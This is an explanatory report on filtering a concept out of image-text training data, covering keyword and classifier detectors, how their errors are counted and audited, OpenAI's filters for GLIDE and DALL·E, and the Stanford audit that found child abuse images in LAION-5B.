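# Filtering a Concept Out of Image-Text Training Data: Keyword Lists, Classifiers, Rewritten Captions and Their Errors

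## What a concept filter is and how its errors are counted

In concept filtering, developers search a dataset for every example of one concept, such as people, nudity, children or paintings, and delete what they find before training an AI model on the rest. They hope the model will never learn the concept.

Image-text datasets consist of images paired with captions. They are used to train image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, and vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and describe the image or answer questions about it. Most pairs come from the web, where the caption is usually alt text, the description of an image in a page's code. Some datasets hold billions of pairs, so paying people to look at every image would cost far too much. Software has to select which pairs to remove instead, and it makes mistakes.

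### Why remove a concept

One motive for filtering is safety. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether removing children from the training data stops image generators from producing sexual images of children. Deleting only the abusive images is not enough, because a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and sexual images of adults may be able to combine the two. For that reason, the child-safety organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

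Another reason to filter is that some images are illegal to possess. LAION searched LAION-5B, its public collection of billions of pairs, for known abuse images by their digital fingerprints and for suspect captions by keyword. A further reason is lack of consent, since the child in a holiday photograph and the painter whose work a web crawler collected were never asked.

Researchers also remove concepts to run controlled experiments. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model can name a zebra when its image and language components have each already learned the concept, but the image-text pairs used to connect them contain no zebras. Even a few zebras left in those pairs would invalidate the test.

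Concept filtering differs from quality filtering, which nearly every dataset goes through. Quality filters discard tiny images, very short captions and captions that do not match their pictures, but they keep a sharp, well-captioned photograph of the unwanted concept. Concept filtering also differs from concept erasure, in which engineers alter a finished model so that it no longer produces the concept. (*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026), a study of harmless concepts that turn harmful in combination, tests several erasure methods.) Filtering happens before training, so a developer who later finds that the filter missed something has to train the model again to fix it. The advantage is that the model is never trained on the material that was removed. Creţu and colleagues note that earlier authors called filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities, though that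 argument depends on how well the filter finds the images.

### The formal definition

People use "data filtering" loosely, and Creţu and colleagues found no agreed definition in either policy documents or research papers. Theirs starts from a concept, meaning a property that an image either shows or does not show, such as "contains a person under 18". A labelling function L takes an image and returns True if the image shows the concept and False if it does not. Call the dataset D. It consists of pairs (x, t), where x is an image and t its caption. Then:

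- the marked subset M contains every pair (x, t) in D for which L(x) = True;
- the filtered dataset is D without M.

If the developer wants to remove several concepts, M contains every pair whose image shows at least one of them.

The function L depends only on the image, so a photograph of a toddler captioned "Sunday in the park" belongs in M, and a photograph of an empty cot captioned "baby's room" does not. L is an ideal that is always correct. In practice, developers use a detector, F, which estimates L from the caption, the image or both. They delete whatever F flags, and the filter's errors are the cases where F and L disagree.

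Before building a detector, a developer has to decide which concept to remove, which can differ from the content the developer wants to prevent. To prevent sexual images of children, Creţu and colleagues remove all images of children, partly because "person under 18" is much easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They still had to decide which depictions count. They include paintings, digital art and pictures of only part of a body, because a generator might combine a child's shape learned from a sculpture with skin texture learned from photographs of adults.

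The developer must also decide which parts of the model to train on the filtered data. Image generators contain a text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. Developers usually reuse one from an earlier model, and it keeps whatever it learned from its own unfiltered data. If the finished model's weights are public, anyone can bring the concept back by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small new dataset.

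### Four kinds of detector

The detector that needs the least computation is a keyword list. If a caption contains a listed word, the filter removes the image-text pair or sends it for further review. A list containing only "child" and "children" misses many references to children, so Creţu and colleagues added synonyms from four dictionaries, plurals, emojis, phrases such as "5-year-old", and misspellings. They found the misspellings by searching their own training captions for words one or two letters away from "girl", "boy", "baby", "child" and "kid". The list grew from 2 entries to 211, and to 556 with words that only sometimes mean a child. The longest version includes "lamb", "monkey", "puppy" and "sprout", so it also removes many farm and garden pictures.

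A keyword filter's errors also depend on how it matches words. A filter that looks for a listed word anywhere in the caption's text will find "brat" inside "celebration". Matching only whole words prevents this but misses any spelling that isn't on the list. Gideoni and colleagues, for example, filtered for "toothbrush" but at first forgot "tooth brush". Only about 20 pairs slipped through, but their larger model then recognised toothbrushes much more often than it should have.

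No amount of expansion helps with words that have several senses. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, needed captions about cookies from LAION and ran into cookie cutters, cookie presses and "Cookie Policy - Cookie Law Compliance". They handed the captions to a caption classifier, a language model that reads a caption and judges whether the image is likely to show the concept. Theirs was OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a handful of worked examples in its instructions to demonstrate that a cookie press is not a cookie and a trash icon is not a bin. (They were selecting captions to study, not deleting them, but the job is the same.)

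A caption classifier can handle ambiguous wording, but it can do little when the caption omits the concept. People leave out whatever seems obvious, which linguists call reporting bias. Hardly anyone writes "yellow banana" under a picture of a yellow banana. Similarly, a parent may caption a photograph of their child with only the name of the beach. Other captions are wrong, such as Gideoni and colleagues' example of zebras captioned as giraffes, and a classifier that reads only the text can't catch these errors.

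So most serious filters check the image as well as the text. One method uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. The CLIP similarity between an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra" measures how well they match, and the filter removes every image that scores above a threshold. Gideoni and colleagues removed an image-text pair if its text named the object or if its CLIP similarity passed the threshold, which they tuned by hand to 0.2 for their small models and 0.25 for the large one. There is no correct threshold, because a lower one removes more of the zebra images but probably also removes more horse images by mistake.

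Other image classifiers learn from labelled examples, and a developer can also ask a vision-language model, "Does this image contain a child?" All these detectors depend on the examples they were trained on. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* measures this dependence using images that are unsafe only because of the concepts they combine. A detector named MultiHeaded caught 21% of these images before extra training on such combinations and 91% after it. The figure dropped to 68% when the test used pairs of concepts absent from the extra training, and a filter over web images often meets such unfamiliar combinations.

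The last method replaces or supplements the web caption with a rewritten caption that a model generates from the image. This gives a keyword list or caption classifier better text to check, as long as the captioning model doesn't miss the concept or mention it when it isn't in the image.

### Counting the errors

Each image-text pair either shows the concept or does not, and the filter either removes it or keeps it, which gives four counts. The usual measures are calculated from these counts. Recall, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of images showing the concept that the filter removes. The false positive rate is the share of images without the concept that it removes. Precision is the share of removed images that show the concept, and the residue is the set of images showing the concept that remain after filtering. Prevalence is the share of all images in the dataset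 that show the concept, and it does not depend on the filter.

In an invented example, a filter with a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 10% runs on 1,000,000 pairs, where the concept has a prevalence of 5%.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the concept | 47,000 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Does not show it | 95,000 | 855,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 142,000 | 858,000 | 1,000,000 |

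The filter misses 3,000 images that show the concept and removes 142,000 images, of which only a third (47,000) show it. It removes the other 95,000 by mistake. These mistakes make up two thirds of the deletions but only a tenth of the images the filter should keep, because there are nineteen times as many images without the concept as with it.

Precision therefore depends as much on the dataset as on the filter. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 90% in a dataset where half the images show the concept, and under 5% where one in 200 does. This matters when a paper reports good figures from a specially prepared test. Rassin and colleagues checked their GPT-4o classifier against human judgments on 1,000 captions, chosen so that 500 met their criteria and 500 did not, and found a recall of 85.8% and a precision of 95.4%. Web captions do not come in that proportion,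 so one cannot assume that both figures would hold for them.

The number of concept images a filter misses grows with the size of the dataset. Filtering cut the concept's share of the example dataset from 5% to about 0.35%, but the same filter applied to a billion pairs would leave three million images of the concept. Whether a model learns from the share or from the absolute number is an empirical question that recall alone cannot answer.

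### Combining detectors

Captions and images fail in different ways, so developers often use two detectors. Under the union rule, they remove a pair if either detector flags it. In a cascade, the second detector checks only the pairs that the first one flags, and developers remove a pair only if both flag it. Medical researchers have worked out the arithmetic for combining two tests in these ways. Doctors call the union rule "believe the positive" and the cascade rule "believe the negative".

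Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formulas for two tests whose errors are independent, so that a miss by one test makes a miss by the other no more and no less likely. If the recalls are r₁ and r₂, then:

- union recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂
- cascade recall = r₁ × r₂

Suppose a caption detector has a recall of 0.5 and an image detector 0.9. Under the union rule the caption detector catches half the concept images and the image detector catches nine tenths of the other half, which makes 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. In a cascade only the images that both detectors catch are removed, and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The same formulas hold for false positive rates. Let these be 0.10 for the caption detector and 0.05 for the image detector, and use the invented dataset again:

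| | Recall | False positive rate | Concept images missed | Other images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption detector alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 25,000 | 95,000 |
| Image detector alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 47,500 |
| Union rule | 0.95 | 0.145 | 2,500 | 137,750 |
| Cascade | 0.45 | 0.005 | 27,500 | 4,750 |

The union rule raises both recall and false positives, while a cascade lowers both. A developer who cannot tolerate misses will choose the union and accept more false positives. A cascade is more precise and also faster to run. If the caption detector goes first and flags 120,000 of the million pairs, the slower image detector has to examine only those. But as Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, a case that the first test misses never reaches the second. A cascade's recall can never be higher than that of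 its weakest stage, so it makes sense to begin with a very broad detector.

All of this assumed that the detectors' errors are independent, but they seldom are. A child who is tiny, half hidden or in the background is hard for an image classifier to spot, and the caption is also least likely to mention that child. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a study of COVID-19 testing, explains that if two tests tend to agree more than chance predicts, the second has a lower recall among the cases that the first one missed, which are the cases a developer adds a second detector to catch.

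*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, corrects for this with a single term, a covariance c that is positive when the tests tend to miss the same cases. It is added to cascade recall, which becomes r₁ × r₂ + c, and subtracted from union recall. For recalls of 0.5 and 0.9, c can range from −0.05 to +0.05, so union recall can range from 0.90 to 1.00 and cascade recall from 0.40 to 0.50. At a union recall of 0.90, the caption detector finds nothing that the image detector missed and adds only false positives.

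Real tests do tend to miss the same cases. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine antibody tests for COVID-19 in pairs. On samples from infected people, both tests came out positive about 1.4 times as often as independence predicts, while on uninfected samples they agreed almost exactly as often as chance predicts. Creţu and colleagues tested child detectors on a set of hand-labelled images. An image detector with a recall of 86.1% and a caption classifier with a recall of 67.5% reached 92.4% under the union rule, where independence would give about 95.5%. Both detectors missed 18 of the 237 images of children, instead of the expected 11. Their combined false-positive rate was 13.3%, close to the 13.6% expected from independent errors, so in this case the union rule caught fewer images of children than independence predicts but produced nearly as many false positives.

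### Auditing recall

Precision is easy to check by counting how many images in a random sample of what the filter removed actually show the concept. Recall is harder to check because it depends on how many such images the filter missed, and nobody has found those yet.

The sound method is to draw a random sample from the dataset before filtering, have people label every image in it, and count how many of the concept images the filter flags. Two members of Creţu's team labelled 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures with human faces. They found 237 with a child and 1,748 without, and set aside 15 on which they disagreed, so even L is not always clear to a careful person. When a concept is rare, most of the labelled images don't show it and so don't help measure recall. A random 1,000 from the invented dataset would contain about 50 that show the concept. If the filter flags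 47 of them, its measured recall is 94%, but with so few concept images the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 84% to 98%.

An auditor can't count misses by inspecting only the removed items, even though the concept is plentiful there. In the example, an auditor who checked all 142,000 deletions would find 47,000 correct ones whether the filter had left behind 300 concept images or 30,000.

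A subtler mistake is to choose test images by a clue that the filter could also use. Creţu and colleagues criticize Caetano and colleagues for this, because they reported 99% detection of children but tested only on child images whose captions contained words such as "children" and "family". Such images are probably easier to detect.

An auditor can also sample the images the filter kept. If n random kept images include no example of the concept, its true rate among all kept images may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no examples in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest rate compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who wrote about it for medical trials.

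In the invented example, a sample of 300 kept images with no concept images in it would still allow a rate of up to 1%, or 8,580 concept images among the 858,000 kept. Recall could then be as low as 85%. With the 3,000 concept images that actually remain, an auditor who checks 300 kept images has about a one-in-three chance of finding none. To show that fewer than 100 remain, the auditor would need to check nearly 26,000 kept images and find none.

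*Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of genetic markers for liver cancer, shows how much sample size can matter. The markers were supposed to be absent from healthy tissue, and 981 candidates did not appear in the healthy samples. But only 8 had real support for their absence once the calculation accounted for the small number of samples, because a small sample will usually miss something rare even when it is present.

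## OpenAI's filters for people, violence and sexual images

In December 2021, researchers at OpenAI described GLIDE, an image generator that could draw realistic pictures from a written prompt and edit existing photographs. They did not release the full model, which would have made convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) explain how they built a smaller model for release, GLIDE (filtered). OpenAI could not check the prompts or results once people had downloaded the model, so the protection had to come from the training data. The team collected several hundred million images from the internet and tried to remove every picture of a person, along with violent images and hate symbols.

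### Removing people from GLIDE's data

The filter for people used images without their captions. To train it, the researchers labelled several thousand random images from the dataset according to whether they showed a human or something human-like.

The researchers resized each image so that its shorter side measured 224 pixels, then took three crops along the longer side, one at each end and one in the middle. A single crop from the centre could have cut off a person at the edge. CLIP turned each crop into a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged the three lists. They then fitted a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of examples, to separate images with people from images without. They shifted this boundary until the classifier missed fewer than 1% of the images of people, which also made it remove more images without people.

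OpenAI first tried a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, which divides an image into squares 32 pixels wide. The resulting filter missed some people who were in dim light or partly hidden. The researchers then switched to ViT-B/16, which uses squares half as wide and so covers the same crop with four times as many. The new filter caught every person they had seen the old one miss, though it could still have had failures that nobody had noticed.

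The researchers tested the finished filter on another 1,024 images. They looked through the ones it had classified as free of people and found no people in them.

By the rule of three, if the 1,024 images were a random sample, pictures of people that get past the filter could still make up as much as 3/1,024 of the dataset, or about 0.29%, at 95% confidence. That is up to 293,000 for every hundred million images collected, or about 880,000 in a dataset of 300 million. Nichol and colleagues do not say how many images they inspected, but these limits do not depend on that number. If the filter removed half the sample, they inspected only 512 images, which doubles the possible rate among kept images, but the filter would also have kept only half the dataset. The true number may have been far smaller.

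The check could not confirm the 1% target either, unless people were common in the sample. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% would require about 300 images of people with no misses, so people would have to appear in at least 29% of the 1,024 images. If they appeared in 10%, the filter's recall could have been as low as 97%.

The researchers also tested the trained model with prompts designed to make it draw people. It never produced a recognisable human, which they took as a sign that the filter had missed very few images of people. The result is better evidence about the model than about the filter, because a generator with only 300 million parameters (the full GLIDE has 3.5 billion) might fail to learn human figures from a small share of missed images, even if there were thousands of them.

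GLIDE (filtered) regained some ability to depict people when combined with other software. A public program used CLIP to steer image generators, repeatedly adjusting a half-finished picture to match the prompt better. When the researchers used GLIDE (filtered) in this program, the prompt "a happy person" produced some face-like shapes, because the program's CLIP model had learned from unfiltered data. Releasing GLIDE (filtered) probably added little risk here, since the program already produced images at least as recognisable with another public generator. Inpainting, or filling in an erased part of a picture, was a more direct way to make images of people. GLIDE (filtered) could still do this, so a user could start with a photograph of a real person and change their surroundings.

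The model still produced stereotyped images after people were filtered out of its training data. It drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and its images for "a religious place" tended to look like churches.

The filtered model also drew an orange triangle and the recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on the same data as the full GLIDE model, although no filter had targeted either one. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset caused this. The two models' training images also came from largely different collections, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering. The team didn't report how many images the people filter removed or how many of those removals were mistakes.

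### Violence and hate symbols

Labelling random images works for people because they appear in so many pictures. Violent images are rarer, and several thousand random images might include only a few, so Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to search the dataset for images that matched words such as "weapon" and "violence". They trained a classifier like the one for people on the few hundred violent and non-violent examples this produced. They then labelled a few hundred more images near the classifier's decision boundary, where its predictions were least certain, retrained it, and repeated this several times. They again set it to miss fewer than 1% of violent images, and again found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024.

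That result is weaker evidence than the same result for people. If 1% of the batch was violent, it contained about ten violent images, and a filter with a recall of only 74% would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all ten. The filter also risked repeating CLIP's errors, because CLIP both found the first examples and supplied the numbers on which the classifier based its decisions. A violent scene that CLIP did not associate with those words was less likely to enter the training examples and perhaps also harder to detect.

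The CLIP search found almost no hate symbols. The researchers concluded that their data sources had probably removed such images already, but they built a filter anyway. They used a web search engine to collect pictures of two symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and trained a classifier on them. They then searched their own dataset for more examples near the classifier's decision boundary, but found only harmless images. They tuned the filter to miss fewer than 1% of the symbols in the collected pictures, but this is weak evidence of its recall on the dataset, where a symbol might be small, blurred or drawn on a wall. They also expected other hate symbols to remain, especially those from outside the United States.

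### Active learning for DALL·E 2

In a 2022 post, OpenAI described how it prepared the training data for DALL·E 2, its next image generator. This time it did not try to remove people, but it did filter out graphic violence and sexual content. It used an extension of GLIDE's method on a dataset that again contained hundreds of millions of images.

OpenAI first wrote a specification of what counted as violent or sexual and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. It then improved the classifiers by active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the images that people label next. A random image is usually an easy case from which the classifier learns little, so OpenAI looked for images the classifier was likely to get wrong.

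To find images the classifier was likely to miss, the developers split the labelled images into training and test sets in hundreds of different ways and trained a classifier on each split. Some violent or sexual images were classified as harmless whenever they were in the test set. For each of these, the developers searched the unlabelled dataset for the images that looked most similar and had people label them. If the classifiers kept missing dimly lit fights, for example, this search would find more of them to train on. It would not help with a type of violent image that was absent from the labelled examples, because each search started from a labelled image.

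Finding likely false alarms was simpler. The developers lowered the classifier's threshold until it flagged nearly all the violent or sexual images along with many harmless ones, and people labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the classifier trained on its own errors and the labellers saw less disturbing material. Training and the similarity search ran on many processors at once, so the automated part of each round took minutes instead of hours or days.

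For the final run over the whole dataset, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that developers can fine-tune a model later to teach it something new, but would find it much harder to remove something it has already learned.

The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy, so precision was below 50%. OpenAI did not publish the finished filters' recall. It tested the filters by training two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic images when prompted for such content. The test shows that the filters had an effect but does not measure how many violating images they missed.

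Losing 5% of the images was probably not a great cost in itself. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, to stop the model from reproducing training images it had seen many times, and this took out almost a quarter of the dataset. Human judges slightly preferred a model trained on what was left. (Near-duplicates are the least useful images to keep, so the same would not hold for every quarter of a dataset.)

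The search for duplicates is also a real example of the union rule. Comparing every image with every other would have taken too long, so OpenAI sorted similar images into 1,024 clusters and compared images only within each cluster. In a test, this found 85% of duplicate pairs, and combining the results of five different sortings raised the figure to 97%. If the misses had been independent, five searches that each found 85% would together have found more than 99.9%, so a pair separated by one sorting was likely to be separated by another.

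### The effect on women and men

The filters made more mistakes on some kinds of images than others. When OpenAI prompted its two versions of GLIDE with "a ceo", the one trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women, and the one trained on filtered data produced images of almost only men.

The developers suggested two explanations. Web images may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter for sexual content would remove more women. The classifiers may also have been biased by how OpenAI defined the categories or trained the classifiers, and so have flagged harmless pictures of women more often than similar pictures of men. A better classifier would fix only the second problem, and OpenAI did not measure how much each contributed.

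OpenAI's filters used only the images, so the developers could measure the imbalance by counting words in the captions before and after filtering to see which subjects had been reduced most. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, there would be about 91 captions with "woman" for every 100 with "man" afterward.

That shift seems too small to explain why a model would draw almost no female executives. The losses may have been larger for some kinds of pictures than others, which two overall word counts can't show. Another possible cause is guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely but reduces variety. Nichol and colleagues had found that guidance amplified the biases of GLIDE (filtered), but OpenAI does not say whether it contributed here.

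To correct the imbalance caused by filtering, OpenAI counted some of the remaining images more heavily during training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of the remaining images. Counting each remaining dog image twice restores the balance.

In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which groups have lost images, so OpenAI trained another classifier to work it out. It showed this classifier images drawn equally from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset and had it estimate the probability p that an image came from the unfiltered one. The weight of each image is then

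weight = p / (1 − p)

An image with p = 0.8 is four times as likely to have come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data, so its weight is 4. In the pet example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered images and 1/3 of the filtered ones, so p for a dog is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and its weight is 1.5. For a cat, p is 3/7 and the weight is 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

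This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Filtering only deletes images, so each remaining image's share of the dataset grows by the same factor. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all the remaining images equal weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could recognise broad categories that had lost many images, but not whether the filter would have removed a particular image.

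After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to a 1% decrease for one word and a 1% increase for the other. OpenAI's post is inconsistent about which word increased, but either way the gap between the two changes fell from eight percentage points to two. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts where the developers had noticed bias.

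Reweighting was meant only to undo the effect of the filter, so a corrected model can still draw more male than female executives. It also cannot restore the variety of the deleted images, because it gives the remaining pictures of women more weight without adding new ones. It may even increase the influence of sexual images that the filter missed, since these probably resemble the deleted images and the classifier would tend to give them high weights.

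### Narrower filters for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the categories it considered most important, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, whose pictures the earlier filters had disproportionately removed. OpenAI did not publish the size of either effect or the new filters' recall and precision.

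Filtering for a narrower concept leaves more borderline images in the data. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, sometimes without being asked. For example, a prompt describing a person enjoying a picnic in the park occasionally led to suggestive pictures. The problem was most noticeable in images of women. OpenAI did not train a comparison model with the old filters, so it is unclear how much of this came from relaxing them.

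By the time of DALL·E 3, the training-data filter was only one of several safeguards. The model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could refuse prompts and block finished images, which it could not do for people who had downloaded GLIDE (filtered). Another classifier checked for sexual content in every image the model produced. OpenAI published test results for this output classifier. They are also relevant to the training-data filters because this classifier was built similarly, with a small classifier on top of CLIP.

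The developers first labelled the classifier's training images by their prompts, marking an image as unsafe if a text filter had judged its prompt unsafe. These labels were often wrong because many unsafe prompts had produced harmless images. To correct them, the developers used an image-checking service from Microsoft and chose its threshold by looking at 1,024 images themselves. As they improved the classifier, its false positive rate on one test set fell from 22.3% to about 10%, while recall stayed close to 88%.

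Images in which only a small area was offensive were much harder to detect. The first classifier caught only one (1.6%) of 64 unsafe test images, many of which were of this kind. To improve it, the developers pasted sexual images into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area. They also pasted harmless images into harmless ones so that the classifier could not just learn to spot pasting. Together with the cleaner labels and better training settings, this raised recall on the 64 images to 64.1%.

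Checking three crops of each image instead of only the centre raised the detection rate again, to 78.1%, though the classifier still missed 14 of the 64 images. GLIDE's people filter had also used three crops, but it averaged their features, which could dilute a small figure that appeared in only one of them. The DALL·E 3 classifier took the highest of the three scores, so a high score on one crop was enough to flag the image. This is the union rule applied within a single image.

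### What OpenAI has disclosed since 2025

OpenAI's image models now have far more users than DALL·E 3 had at its launch. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people were making four billion images a week with them by November 2026. The company has recently said little about filtering the models' training data. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) states that it avoids and filters material showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of children.

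OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) has no section on training data, but it gives detailed results for the checks on prompts and finished images. In a test that produced 685 images violating OpenAI's policies, the image check caught 87.3%, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and at least one of the two caught 96.1%. If their errors were independent, they would have caught about 97.1% between them, so they had only a slight tendency to miss the same cases.

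OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026 for the next version, has one paragraph on training data. In it, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers that "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors. OpenAI does not explain how the classifiers work, how much they remove or how many harmful images they miss.

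OpenAI does publish such details for some other classifiers. In November 2026 it released a model card for one that detects images of child sexual abuse and is meant for child-safety systems (OpenAI, 2026). The card has sections on the dataset's composition, performance across demographic groups, precision in live use and known limitations.

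## Safety filters on public web datasets, and the audits that followed

OpenAI keeps its training images private, so nobody outside the company can count what its filters missed. But the German nonprofit LAION published its dataset, so outside researchers could search it for images that should not have been there. LAION-5B, released in March 2022, has 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image, its caption and a few scores. Anyone training a model on it must first download the images from the websites that host them.

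### How LAION screened LAION-5B

LAION began with more than 50 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, explain that they discarded about 90% of these on quality grounds alone, because the CLIP similarity between image and caption was too low.

To find illegal images, LAION used CLIP again and compared the images and captions with a list of unwanted terms. This could catch an abusive image with an innocent caption if CLIP associated the picture with one of the terms. David Thiel, who later audited the dataset, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that some of the terms were badly chosen. His example was "underaged". People who post abuse images do not use the word, and it names a legal category that a model like CLIP has hardly learned to recognize in pictures.

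LAION did not check the images against the lists of hashes that child-protection organisations maintain for known abuse images. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from an image, so developers can use the lists without seeing the material. Such a check could not have detected new abuse images, but Thiel thought it would have removed every known one while LAION was assembling the dataset.

LAION handled legal sexual content differently, giving each pair a score and deleting nothing. A small classifier uses the numbers that CLIP computes for an image to estimate the probability that the image is pornographic or sexualised. Developers can choose their own threshold. In *LAION-5B*, the dataset's public announcement, Beaumont (2022) counts images that score above 0.5 as unsafe. By that standard, 2.9% of the English pairs, 3.3% of the pairs in other languages and 3% of those with no identifiable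 language were unsafe, about 180 million pairs in total.

On a test set of 3,000 hand-labelled images, half of them unsafe, the classifier was right 96.1% of the time. That accuracy may not hold for the whole dataset. If the test errors had been evenly split between misses and false alarms, the classifier would have flagged 3.9% of the harmless test images, but it flagged only about 3.1% of LAION-5B, safe and unsafe images together. Either most of the test errors were misses or the harmless test images were harder to classify than typical web images. Schuhmann and colleagues reported a recall of 96.45% and a false positive rate of 7.96% for an earlier version of the classifier, which suggests the second explanation.

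If 2% of the pairs in LAION-5B were sexual, a classifier with 96% recall would miss about 4.7 million of them. Beaumont nevertheless wrote that the tags removed almost all unsafe results from LAION's search page, and expected a generator trained on the data not to produce "unexpectedly unsafe images". Schuhmann and colleagues were more cautious and advised developers not to rely on the tags to make a dataset safe enough for a finished product.

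### The Stanford audit

In 2023 Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). These images were so rare that a random sample of a million links would probably have included none of the ones the audit eventually found. Thiel therefore combined several methods of searching where such images were most likely to be.

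The law also barred the researchers from looking for such images themselves. They viewed no abusive images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. These fingerprints are perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Thiel recalled a default limit of five links a second, at which checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years.

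The team began with the images that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. When PhotoDNA found a match, the team passed the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view child sexual abuse material. The Centre's staff then confirmed or rejected the match.

The team then used each confirmed image to find others. CLIP gives images with similar content similar numbers, so the researchers could look up a confirmed image's nearest neighbours without opening any of them. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that PhotoDNA had found 27 matches in one segment of the data, and that their neighbours included 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those still online, about one in 22. The 88 were copies of only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight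 times.

PhotoDNA can only recognise images that have been reported, so the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for unreported ones and sent the highest-scoring images to the Canadian centre. Finally, the team compared the fingerprints stored in LAION-5B with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. This worked even for images that had gone offline, but the fingerprints were cryptographic hashes, which change completely if a single pixel changes.

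The audit searched more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The confirmed images amount to about one in every 5.8 million pairs in the whole dataset.

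Thiel's report calls the result a "significant undercount". According to IT World Canada, the report's reasons are that the hash lists were incomplete, many images had gone offline, the team had no access to the original downloads, and the classifiers for unsafe content were not very accurate. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other images, the number originally online would have been 43% higher than the number found. They probably disappeared faster, because child-protection organisations work to have them taken down. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times the number found, but described this as a gut feeling.

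Most of the abuse images found had a score above 0.9 on LAION's classifier, partly because the team started its search with the highest-scoring images. A developer who had discarded everything above 0.9 would still have avoided most of the images that the audit identified. The people who trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, did not remove images with scores above 0.9.

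### How LAION cleaned the dataset

LAION took its datasets offline the day before the Stanford report appeared (LAION, 2023). Deleting the links to abuse images and publishing a corrected version would have created a new danger, because anyone with a copy of the original could have compared the two versions to identify the deleted links.

In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its fingerprints of the original images with lists from three sources. LAION (2024) reports these results:

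| Source of the list | Hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

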